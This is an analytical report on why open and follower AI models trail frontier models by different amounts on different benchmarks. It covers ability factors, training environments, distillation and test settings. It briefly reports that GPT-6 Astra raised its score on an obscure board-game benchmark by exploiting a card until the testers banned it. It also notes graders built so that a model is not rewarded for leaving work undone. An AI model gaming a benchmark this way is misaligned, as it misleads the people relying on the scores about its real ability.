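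Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested several possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. One structure had a single general ability, and another added a separate ability for each benchmark. The researchers used each structure to predict whether answers left out of the fit were correct. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the single-ability structure assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one 90% of the time. The general-plus-specific structure did so 95% of the time.

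A structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 95%, but it explained the correlations between answers less well, so the general-plus-specific structure was the better overall description. This result fits the idea that followers can have different lags on different benchmarks. However, the part specific to a benchmark isn't necessarily a useful skill, and may include familiarity with a question format. Many of the models were modified copies of a few base models, so the results may not apply to rival frontier developers.

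Zhu's study covers models closer to the frontier. It used Artificial Analysis data from July 2026 on 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. All 96 had scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which tested paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu asked whether those four measured a distinct ability, and two reasonable tests gave different results.

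The first test removed the effect of release date and checked whether the four work benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, because only one general factor passed the usual statistical threshold. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before the adjustment for date and 59.6% after it, but the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero.

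For the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11. The average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variance on the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted the work benchmarks less accurately, the average did better than the three factors. The three factors also helped predict the eight non-work benchmarks, so there seems to be some extra structure that is not specific to professional work.

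The average explains 77% of the variance, but its typical error was still nearly half a standard deviation of the scores across all 96 configurations. An error of that size matters little when comparing a frontier model with a weak one, but it can exceed the gap between two models near the top of the table.

Researchers have not settled how many abilities benchmarks measure. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors, and notes that the count depends on the rule for which factors to keep. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that are too narrow. *The Price of Intelligence* leaves the question open because too few models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

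### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" reading, there are many separate abilities that each require their own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities at once.

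If the deep reading is right, a follower that catches up on a few good benchmarks has probably caught up on most other tasks too. Under the contingent reading, the follower has to catch up separately in each area, so a short lag on popular benchmarks is weak evidence of a short lag on tasks it has not worked on. The lag could stay long wherever the leader invests and the follower does not.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every ability improved together. This evidence is not decisive either, because training on specialized tasks could improve performance on others.

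A better test would use a task that developers have not trained their models to do. If the deep reading is right, scores on that task should follow general capability, whichever company made the model. If the contingent reading is right, they should follow it much less closely. The test should compare models released at about the same time, since newer models would probably do better than much older ones under either reading.

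Such a task is hard to find because outsiders do not know what developers train on. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. The best-known unusual tests may therefore make models look more uneven than they are.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, so models cannot have memorised the answers. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* groups 27 benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them, and places the chess puzzles with SWE-Bench Verified and tests of professional work. This slightly favours the deep reading, since chess has little commercial value. However, the author warns that many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. Developers may well also have trained their models on other chess problems.

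Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes closer to the ideal test. It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. Very different scores on these puzzles between two rivals with similar general capability would count against the deep reading. It would take several such pairs, because scores on a 100-question test are noisy.

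Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. Models play it repeatedly, take notes and try to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI plots each model's results against the score its ECI predicts, which shows whether one company's models consistently do better or worse than expected.

Early models barely improved with practice and scored far below an expert human. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then did much better, partly by exploiting a card that let it avoid many of the game's difficulties. Epoch AI banned the card and now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average. Such a large gain on an obscure game is some evidence that abilities transfer to unfamiliar tasks, as the deep reading predicts. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew that OpenAI had not trained the model on similar games or on long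 tasks that require note-taking.

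## How developers' training choices produce uneven results

Some of a model's strengths and weaknesses come from specialization, which is a developer's decision to invest in some abilities over others, but some have other causes. For example, almost any company can train a model to program more easily than to do accountancy, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check a new program by running it. The cause affects how long a lag is likely to last. A company can reverse a decision within a few releases, but more attention alone won't quickly fix a weakness that comes from scarce data or a small model.

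### Claude in software and mathematics

Anthropic's models are the clearest measured case. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI predicts. It compared each model's general ECI with its SWE-ECI and Math-ECI, the versions of the index for those two subjects. The software advantage appears in most generations, including recent ones. The mathematics shortfall may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have Math-ECIs within one point of their general ECIs, and earlier models had larger gaps.

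A difference of a few points can change which of two close rivals is ahead. Suppose Anthropic's model and a competitor's both have a general ECI of 155. The competitor's model also scores 155 on both SWE-ECI and Math-ECI, while Anthropic's scores 157 on SWE-ECI and 152 on Math-ECI. At the frontier's pace of about 1.17 points a month, Anthropic would be 1.7 months ahead in software and 2.6 months behind in mathematics.

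The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast between fields. The general ECI includes the software tests, so a strong software result raises the general ECI and makes the mathematics score look weaker by comparison.

A company can lead in mathematics even if mathematics is a relative weakness for it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Opus 4.5, released about seven months before Fable 5, had scored below 10%, though perhaps on an older version of the tier. Anthropic may have put more effort into mathematics, but the score alone can't show that. Fable 5 was much stronger all round, and a model with a high enough general ECI would lead on FrontierMath even if mathematics were its weakest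 subject.

### GLM-5.3 and the same base model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, partly through examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is closer to an experiment because, according to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every gain comes from post-training.

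The next table combines Z.ai's scores with independent ones from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)*.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Long software tasks | Z.ai | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | Z.ai | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| CyberGym | Finds vulnerabilities | Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Builds exploits | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
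| ExploitGym (six-hour limit) | Builds exploits | Z.ai | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert questions | Z.ai | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows | Artificial Analysis | 28% | 62% |
| SciCode | Writes scientific code | Artificial Analysis | 51% | 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 42% |
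| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | Artificial Analysis | 10% | 11% |
| CritPt | Solves research-level physics problems | Artificial Analysis | 21% | 19% |

GLM-5.3 improved greatly at agentic work but hardly at all at answering hard questions. The contrast appears even within Humanity's Last Exam, where the model gained almost eight points in Z.ai's version with tools but only one point in Artificial Analysis' version, which apparently has none. The testers and settings differ, but the results suggest that the extra training made the model better at finding and checking answers without adding much knowledge. The one exception among the knowledge tests was AA-Omniscience, where GLM-5.3 rose from 4 to 14 on a scale from −100 to 100. That test penalizes false answers but not refusals, so a model can gain on it by admitting ignorance more often.

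Z.ai's page alone would not reveal this pattern, because it lists no mathematics test and no plain test of knowledge.

In the roughly two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Z.ai's lags behind Anthropic moved in opposite directions. On AutomationBench, Z.ai's results put GLM-5.2 15 points below Claude Opus 4.8 but GLM-5.3 two points above Fable 5, so the measured lag disappeared. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 passed Opus 4.8 and came within three points of Fable 5. If Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to score that high, the lag was about two months.

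The lag on CritPt grew because GLM-5.3 scored no higher than its predecessor, which was released two months earlier. If the scores had been equal, the date the leader first reached that score would not have changed, so time-to-match would have grown by those two months. GLM-5.3 scored two points lower, which could only lengthen the lag further, although a drop that small may be chance.

*The Batch*'s article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. Z.ai also wrote that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. In log-odds, GLM-5.3 gained 1.3 on ExploitBench and 0.5 on CyberGym. The model therefore seems to have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, unless scores on ExploitBench rise much more steeply with ability.

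### Training environments

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai mainly expanded its collection of reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a software project or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can act. Each task in an environment has an instruction and a grader, often a program, that scores the model's attempt. Training then adjusts the model toward attempts that scored well.

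Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them about this market. Several said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

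At these prices, a company has to choose which fields to train for. Barber and Denain describe coding as a major source of demand and office work as a major area of growth. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve other abilities. A company that followed this market would improve its models faster at software and office work than at mathematics, even if it didn't intend to make them uneven.

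A weak model also learns less from the same environment. Many training methods compare several attempts at one task, and if all of them fail, there is nothing to learn from. A model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once if its success rate is 2% per attempt, but only a 6% chance if its success rate is 0.1%. A follower that buys the leader's hardest tasks therefore has to improve its model until it sometimes solves them before it can train on them effectively.

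Access to environments also differs between leaders and followers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Lambert argues that leading US companies pay huge sums for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If so, followers would trail most in fields where the leaders have only recently begun buying environments. Lambert expects followers to struggle particularly with accounting, law and healthcare, because the data for such work is more private than code.

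A follower can also build its own training environments. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai used AI agents to create environments modelled on real software projects, and a separate agent to check that each exercise had a solution. Some exercises took days to complete. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected work that was unstarted or unfinished. Without that check, training could reward a model for leaving the work undone.

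GLM-5.3 is good evidence that more post-training can change a model's profile quickly. It is weaker evidence that adding environments in particular has this effect, because Z.ai increased the variety of tasks and the computing power at the same time.

### Customers and computing power

Customers can reinforce a developer's specialization. When programmers use a coding agent, its developer learns which tasks matter and where the model fails, and can turn those tasks into training material. Barber and Denain give the coding company Cursor as an example of a developer that can use customer data this way. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credit Anthropic with the first successful combination of a coding model and the software around it, and estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since the general release of Claude Code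 in May 2025. That revenue gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep improving at software, but no public measurement isolates how much customers' data improved the models.

Computing power has a less direct effect on unevenness. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A shortage of that size should lengthen a follower's lag in every field. It makes the lags uneven when the follower concentrates its limited computing power on a few abilities. The leaders' budgets are also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at about fourfold a year.

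### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower gain some of the abilities that the leader paid to develop. It may work better for some abilities than for others, which would make the follower's lag longer on some benchmarks than on others.

Epoch AI examined smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training them on R1's outputs. Ordinary models needed hundreds or thousands of times more pretraining compute to match the distilled models on the MATH test, but only several times more to match them on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found this difference suspicious and warned against relying on particular benchmarks.

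The scores themselves are weaker evidence of uneven transfer than they look:

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Distilled model with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 4.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.15 |

The smaller model scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but well below it on the other two tests, measured in percentage points. The three gaps are almost equal when measured in log-odds. The gap on MATH could therefore look smaller largely because scores on that test are close to the maximum.

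The case for expecting a difference between reasoning and knowledge is stronger. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall. A small model can learn a larger model's way of working through problems without having room to store all the larger model's knowledge.

Whether leading Chinese companies depend on distillation is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic alleged that the campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which it called Claude's most differentiated capabilities. Anthropic did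 not name Z.ai. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the alleged distillation would have given Moonshot AI and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully. Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's alleged share as negligible. Assuming the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, however, DeepSeek would have collected roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI found that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's share might therefore have been enough to help with a narrow skill, though not with a whole flagship model.

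Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". They are greatest where a developer has not yet built its own training for an ability. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert cites CritPt as an area where US companies are far ahead and a follower could use a leader's answers to get started. This could solve the problem of a model that can't learn a task by reinforcement because it never succeeds at it. The follower would still need extensive training on its own model's attempts, because another model's outputs can't replace them. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation gives a useful start but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Anthropic disagrees and attributes Chinese companies' advances in significant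 part to capabilities taken from American models.

If distillation were the main cause of uneven lags, followers should be closest to the leader in the abilities they copied. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit this pattern well, since it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, a software benchmark, but beat it on school mathematics. Distillation may still have contributed, since the model might have been even further behind on software without it.

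The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes a more specific test for distillation. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public outputs should learn little about building exploits. The article connects this to Kimi K3's weak cyber results and to an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable, but includes no reply from the company. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much.

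This explanation fits Kimi K3's results, but so would a lack of training in exploitation. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score within two months, which shows that a trailing developer can improve quickly at a skill that Claude's filters restrict.

### Whether followers can keep up

Epoch AI doubts that distillation and other shortcuts can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Its April 2026 analysis considers three ways a follower might need less computing power. The follower could invent better methods, but leaders have more computing power for experiments and can pay more for researchers. It could copy published or leaked methods, but leaders can copy too, and even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run. Epoch AI thinks the third way, distillation, helps followers most and probably narrows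 the tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

That conclusion is about broad ability, and Epoch AI adds that the savings can be much larger for a company that wants only a few narrow capabilities. A follower could therefore match the leader at coding agents, as GLM-5.3 nearly did, without having the resources to match it in every area.

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert puts more weight on Z.ai's skill and business choices in explaining the model. Z.ai has built language models since 2021, is very good at post-training, and probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Lambert thinks this difference in release speed is probably the largest factor keeping Chinese companies near the frontier. A steady difference affects every lag equally, so it can't explain why lags vary between benchmarks. But Lambert also suggests that Chinese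 companies use the extra time to raise their benchmark scores, and training aimed at the tests would affect some lags more than others.

Lambert also thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve large businesses with many different uses, while a company with fewer established customers can concentrate on the most valuable uses. Z.ai's flagship models also accept only text, so nobody can compute their lag on tests with images. Lambert sees Z.ai as strong in post-training and Moonshot AI as strong in pretraining, so two trailing developers with similar overall lags may have different weaknesses.

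Followers' results would be somewhat uneven even if they copied everything the leader did. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader introduces a new kind of ability and other companies then learn to reproduce it. By their composite scores, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the agentic era that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. A follower that adopts every new ability half a year late will match the leader on old, saturated tests but trail by half a year on new ones, even if it hasn't specialized in anything.

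### Telling the explanations apart

Claude's advantage in software has persisted across generations, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. Its developer may not have decided to prioritize coding afresh for each model, though. According to SemiAnalysis, developers buy a training environment once and reuse it for later models, and they also feed records of earlier training runs into new ones, so an old investment in coding can keep improving later models. Claude's shortfall in mathematics has been less stable, which fits a low priority better than a lasting inability. It is harder to judge whether GLM's strengths persist. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model, describes large gains in coding and long tasks, but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and so are not independent generations.

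Independent tests of the same ability should also agree, but for Claude they agree only in part. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a software test and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had no clear lead on that test, because Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 41.5%, was smaller than the margins of error of about six points. Mercor also sells training environments to AI companies. On Cloutier and colleagues' set of agentic tests, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5, even though they thought Opus 4.5 was more reliable to use. Anthropic's models therefore tend to do better in software on average, but may not lead on a particular test.

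The evidence is more consistent for GLM-5.3's improvement in agentic work. Artificial Analysis measured a larger gain in office automation than Z.ai did. KrASIA reports a "dominance score" of 78% for GLM-5.3 and 88% for Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, which the company Proximal ran. GLM-5.2 scored 67.5%. In cyber, CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, but on AISI's long network attack it only matched the older Opus 4.5. Agreement between tests makes it less likely that an uneven lag is an accident of one test, but it doesn't show what causes the unevenness.

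GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, so a larger network or new pretraining can't explain its gains. But Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training environments, extra computing power or another model's outputs. The cause of Claude's improvement in mathematics is even less certain, because Anthropic has published no similar before-and-after comparison.

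Developers' stated priorities best explain uneven results when they were stated before the results were known. In February 2026, six months before GLM-5.3's coding gains, *GLM-5* reported that Z.ai had prioritized code and reasoning early in pretraining. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called GLM-5.3 "built to code", but only at its launch, when the scores were known. Z.ai's launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, also described moving its environments from coding exercises toward "real units of expert work". That matches the model's rise in office automation, but it too was written after the model was finished. Cloutier and colleagues observe that Anthropic never competed for the top of the reasoning leaderboards while it was making Claude the default coding agent. This is an outside interpretation, but it fits Claude's profile.

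For both companies, the evidence favours specialization in software over chance. It doesn't show whether training environments or distillation caused a follower's short lag in coding, because suppliers sell environments for the same abilities that Anthropic accuses its rivals of copying. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the post-training from the same base model without the distilled data, keep the environments and computing power the same, and publish both sets of scores.

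## How test conditions and test selection change the lag

The measured lag between two models depends on which tests analysts run and how they run them. For example, CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

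DeepSeek interpreted its own results less favourably than CAISI did. The programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepSeek as saying that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests, fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls that range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead.

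### What each suite contains

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives percentage scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 20 tests, which fall into five groups.

| Tests in DeepSeek's report | Number | V4 Pro's average lead over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 2 | +9.9 points |
| Competition mathematics | 4 | +5.4 points |
| Other knowledge tests and short programming problems | 4 | −0.1 points |
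| Agentic tests | 8 | −0.2 points |
| Very long documents | 2 | −9.6 points |
| All | 20 | +1.0 points |

V4 Pro leads by one point on average, and no single group of tests is responsible for the near-tie. The two models are level if we leave out either factual recall or mathematics. They are level even on the agentic tests, where followers often do worst.

CAISI's result depends on fewer tests, because V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. DeepSeek reported none of these three, and adding them to its 20 tests would put V4 Pro only 1.2 points behind. So the difference between a two-month and an eight-month lag comes mainly from whether a suite includes these three hard tests and how much weight it gives them.

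CAISI's chart of the two suites exaggerates the contrast, because it leaves out the benchmarks in CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro did not trail. But the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

DeepSeek also wrote some tests of its own, and two of them, with only 30 tasks each, suggest different lags. On programming tasks from its engineers' work, V4 Pro passed 67%, against 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5. That puts it five to seven months behind Anthropic, which is closer to CAISI's estimate than to the near-tie on DeepSeek's agentic benchmarks. On office tasks in Chinese, however, human judges who did not know which model wrote each answer rated V4 Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons.

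### The same benchmark run twice

Two benchmarks appear in both suites, so we can compare results for the same models on the same test.

| Benchmark | Published by | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | CAISI | 74% | 79% |

Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own runs and found that most matched closely. So, at least on simple tests, a flattering lag is more likely to come from a developer's choice of benchmarks than from inflated scores.

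On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored seven points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored two points lower. Chance may explain part of the difference, since V4 Pro's score has a standard error of almost three points. CAISI tends to get lower scores on this test than other testers do, and it attributes this to its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

### Public and private benchmarks

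In the 17-benchmark study mentioned earlier, open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it passed several thresholds that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair once. This left about 110 crossings, to which they fitted smoothed trend lines.

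Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the researchers rejected a crossing if an untested model would probably have crossed first and changed the lag much. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some that they thought too strict. Ihle, who runs WeirdML and worked on the study, wants benchmarks that cover both open and closed models well, span a long period and give directly comparable results, but says only a few do.

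The study dates each lag to the open model's release, so it leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached yet. This makes today's lag comparable with earlier ones. However, if open models take two years to catch up on a test, that test adds nothing to the estimate until they do.

Lags on both kinds of benchmark were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite trend: open models took half as long to catch up in each new era of AI development. They timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era on a composite score, while the 17-benchmark study counts crossings at many levels. The choice of tests and reference models can therefore change both the size of a lag and whether it grows or shrinks over time.

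The measured lag is about four months longer on private tests, but this may not be due to secrecy alone, because the private tests also cover different subjects. The lag was clearly longest in the reasoning category, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. We therefore can't tell from the study whether open models trail there because they are worse at reasoning or because their developers couldn't prepare for the questions. Mathematics has a similar problem, because the private FrontierMath is much harder than public tests such as GSM8K. A cleaner comparison would randomly divide one set of new questions into a public half and a private half, then track results on both for a year or two.

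Several of the study's possible errors would make the lag on private tests look too long:

- To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly.
- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that got a lucky score. If a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky.
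- OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing through a company's own servers exposes ARC-AGI questions to that company. Either could help closed models to reach a threshold early.

Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from developers themselves, which adds uncertainty without an obvious direction.

Public tests may understate the lag, because developers can train on the questions (contamination) or on very similar ones. Epoch AI warns that contamination may inflate scores, especially on the MATH benchmark, because developers have trained many models on mathematics that may overlap with it. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38% reused material from existing tests, so even a new benchmark may contain familiar questions. Contamination shortens a follower's lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader.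 Lambert thinks that Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than US companies do, but that this alone can't explain their high scores. The 17-benchmark study suggests that followers may be even further behind in real work than on private tests, because all developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to mark.

### Prompts

The prompt can change a model's mathematics scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without that prompt, scores on the three school contests were 5–10% lower.

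On a nearly saturated test, the prompt can change the lag by many months. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME with the prompt. In CAISI's July table, the first US model to score that high was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 89% to 94%. GPT-5, which is ten months older than GLM-5.2, had scored 92%, so the lag on this test could have been ten months or more.

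A tester who omits the developer's recommended prompt may make a follower's lag too long, while a prompt tuned for the follower alone makes it too short. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave V4 Pro's strongest mode a special prompt asking it to prove rigorously that its answer was right. If the other models received only a plain prompt, some of V4 Pro's lead in competition mathematics may come from the prompt.

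Multiple-choice tests seem less sensitive to prompt wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

### Scaffolds and token budgets

The scaffold affects agentic scores more than anything else the tester controls. Epoch AI reports that changing it moved scores on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Weaker models tend to be more sensitive to the scaffold, so a poor one probably lengthens a follower's lag on agentic tests. The SWE-Bench results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 fit that pattern.

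Conversely, a plain scaffold may shorten the follower's lag by holding back a leader that has trained its model to work in its own coding product. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the developers' own products for finding out the most that AI can do, so the two approaches measure different lags.

Some scaffolds are subtly incompatible with a model. V4 Pro normally keeps its earlier reasoning while it works with tools, but *DeepSeek-V4* warns that this may fail if a scaffold returns the results of commands as if they were new messages from the user. The model then has to reconstruct its plan at each step. CAISI followed DeepSeek's settings for preserving reasoning, so this fault probably doesn't explain its lower SWE-Bench score. The connection between the scaffold and the model can matter as much. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported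 that scores on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

Token budgets also affect long tasks. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the cyber challenges. The formula counts every token the model writes in full, each distinct token it reads at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. Repeats add up because a scaffold resends the conversation at every step. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct ones and receives ten million in total. It has used

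200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens,

which is almost the whole SWE-Bench budget.

A tight token budget lengthens a follower's lag if its model needs more tokens than the leader's to do the same work. DeepSeek's staff complained that V4 Pro sometimes overthinks. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 Pro scored 73.6% on SWE-Bench Verified with reasoning switched off and 80.6% at its highest setting, so a budget that cut its reasoning short could lower its score by several points. On the HMMT mathematics contest, the same change raised its score from 31.7% to 95.2%. But budgets don't always matter, as AISI found when it raised them twentyfold on short hacking tasks.

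### Quantization and hosting

Quantization means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster and needs less memory. Too much quantization can make an open-weight model perform worse and lengthen its lag. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because Z.ai appears to serve users that version. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, which suggests quantization did little harm on tests with short answers. Small errors could still accumulate over a long agentic task, and these checks would not reveal them. DeepSeek reduced the risk for V4 Pro by training it to work with 4-bit numbers in the parts that take up most of its memory.

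Hosting can have a much larger effect, because many companies offer the same open-weight model and some make mistakes. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. According to The Decoder, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts refused requests when busy, cut answers short or allowed too little text for the model to finish reasoning.

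Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it does not do in its published benchmark results, so a careful tester would see a smaller difference. But on a test as shallow as WeirdML, losing even five points at around 50% makes a model look about two months further behind.

These problems mostly lengthen the lags of new open-weight models, because hosts need time to fix their software and testers want results quickly. They are also worse for private tests, because the developer's own service is usually the most reliable way to run a model, but sending it private questions could expose them. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so bad hosting can't explain the eight-month lag it found for V4 Pro.

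### Repeated attempts

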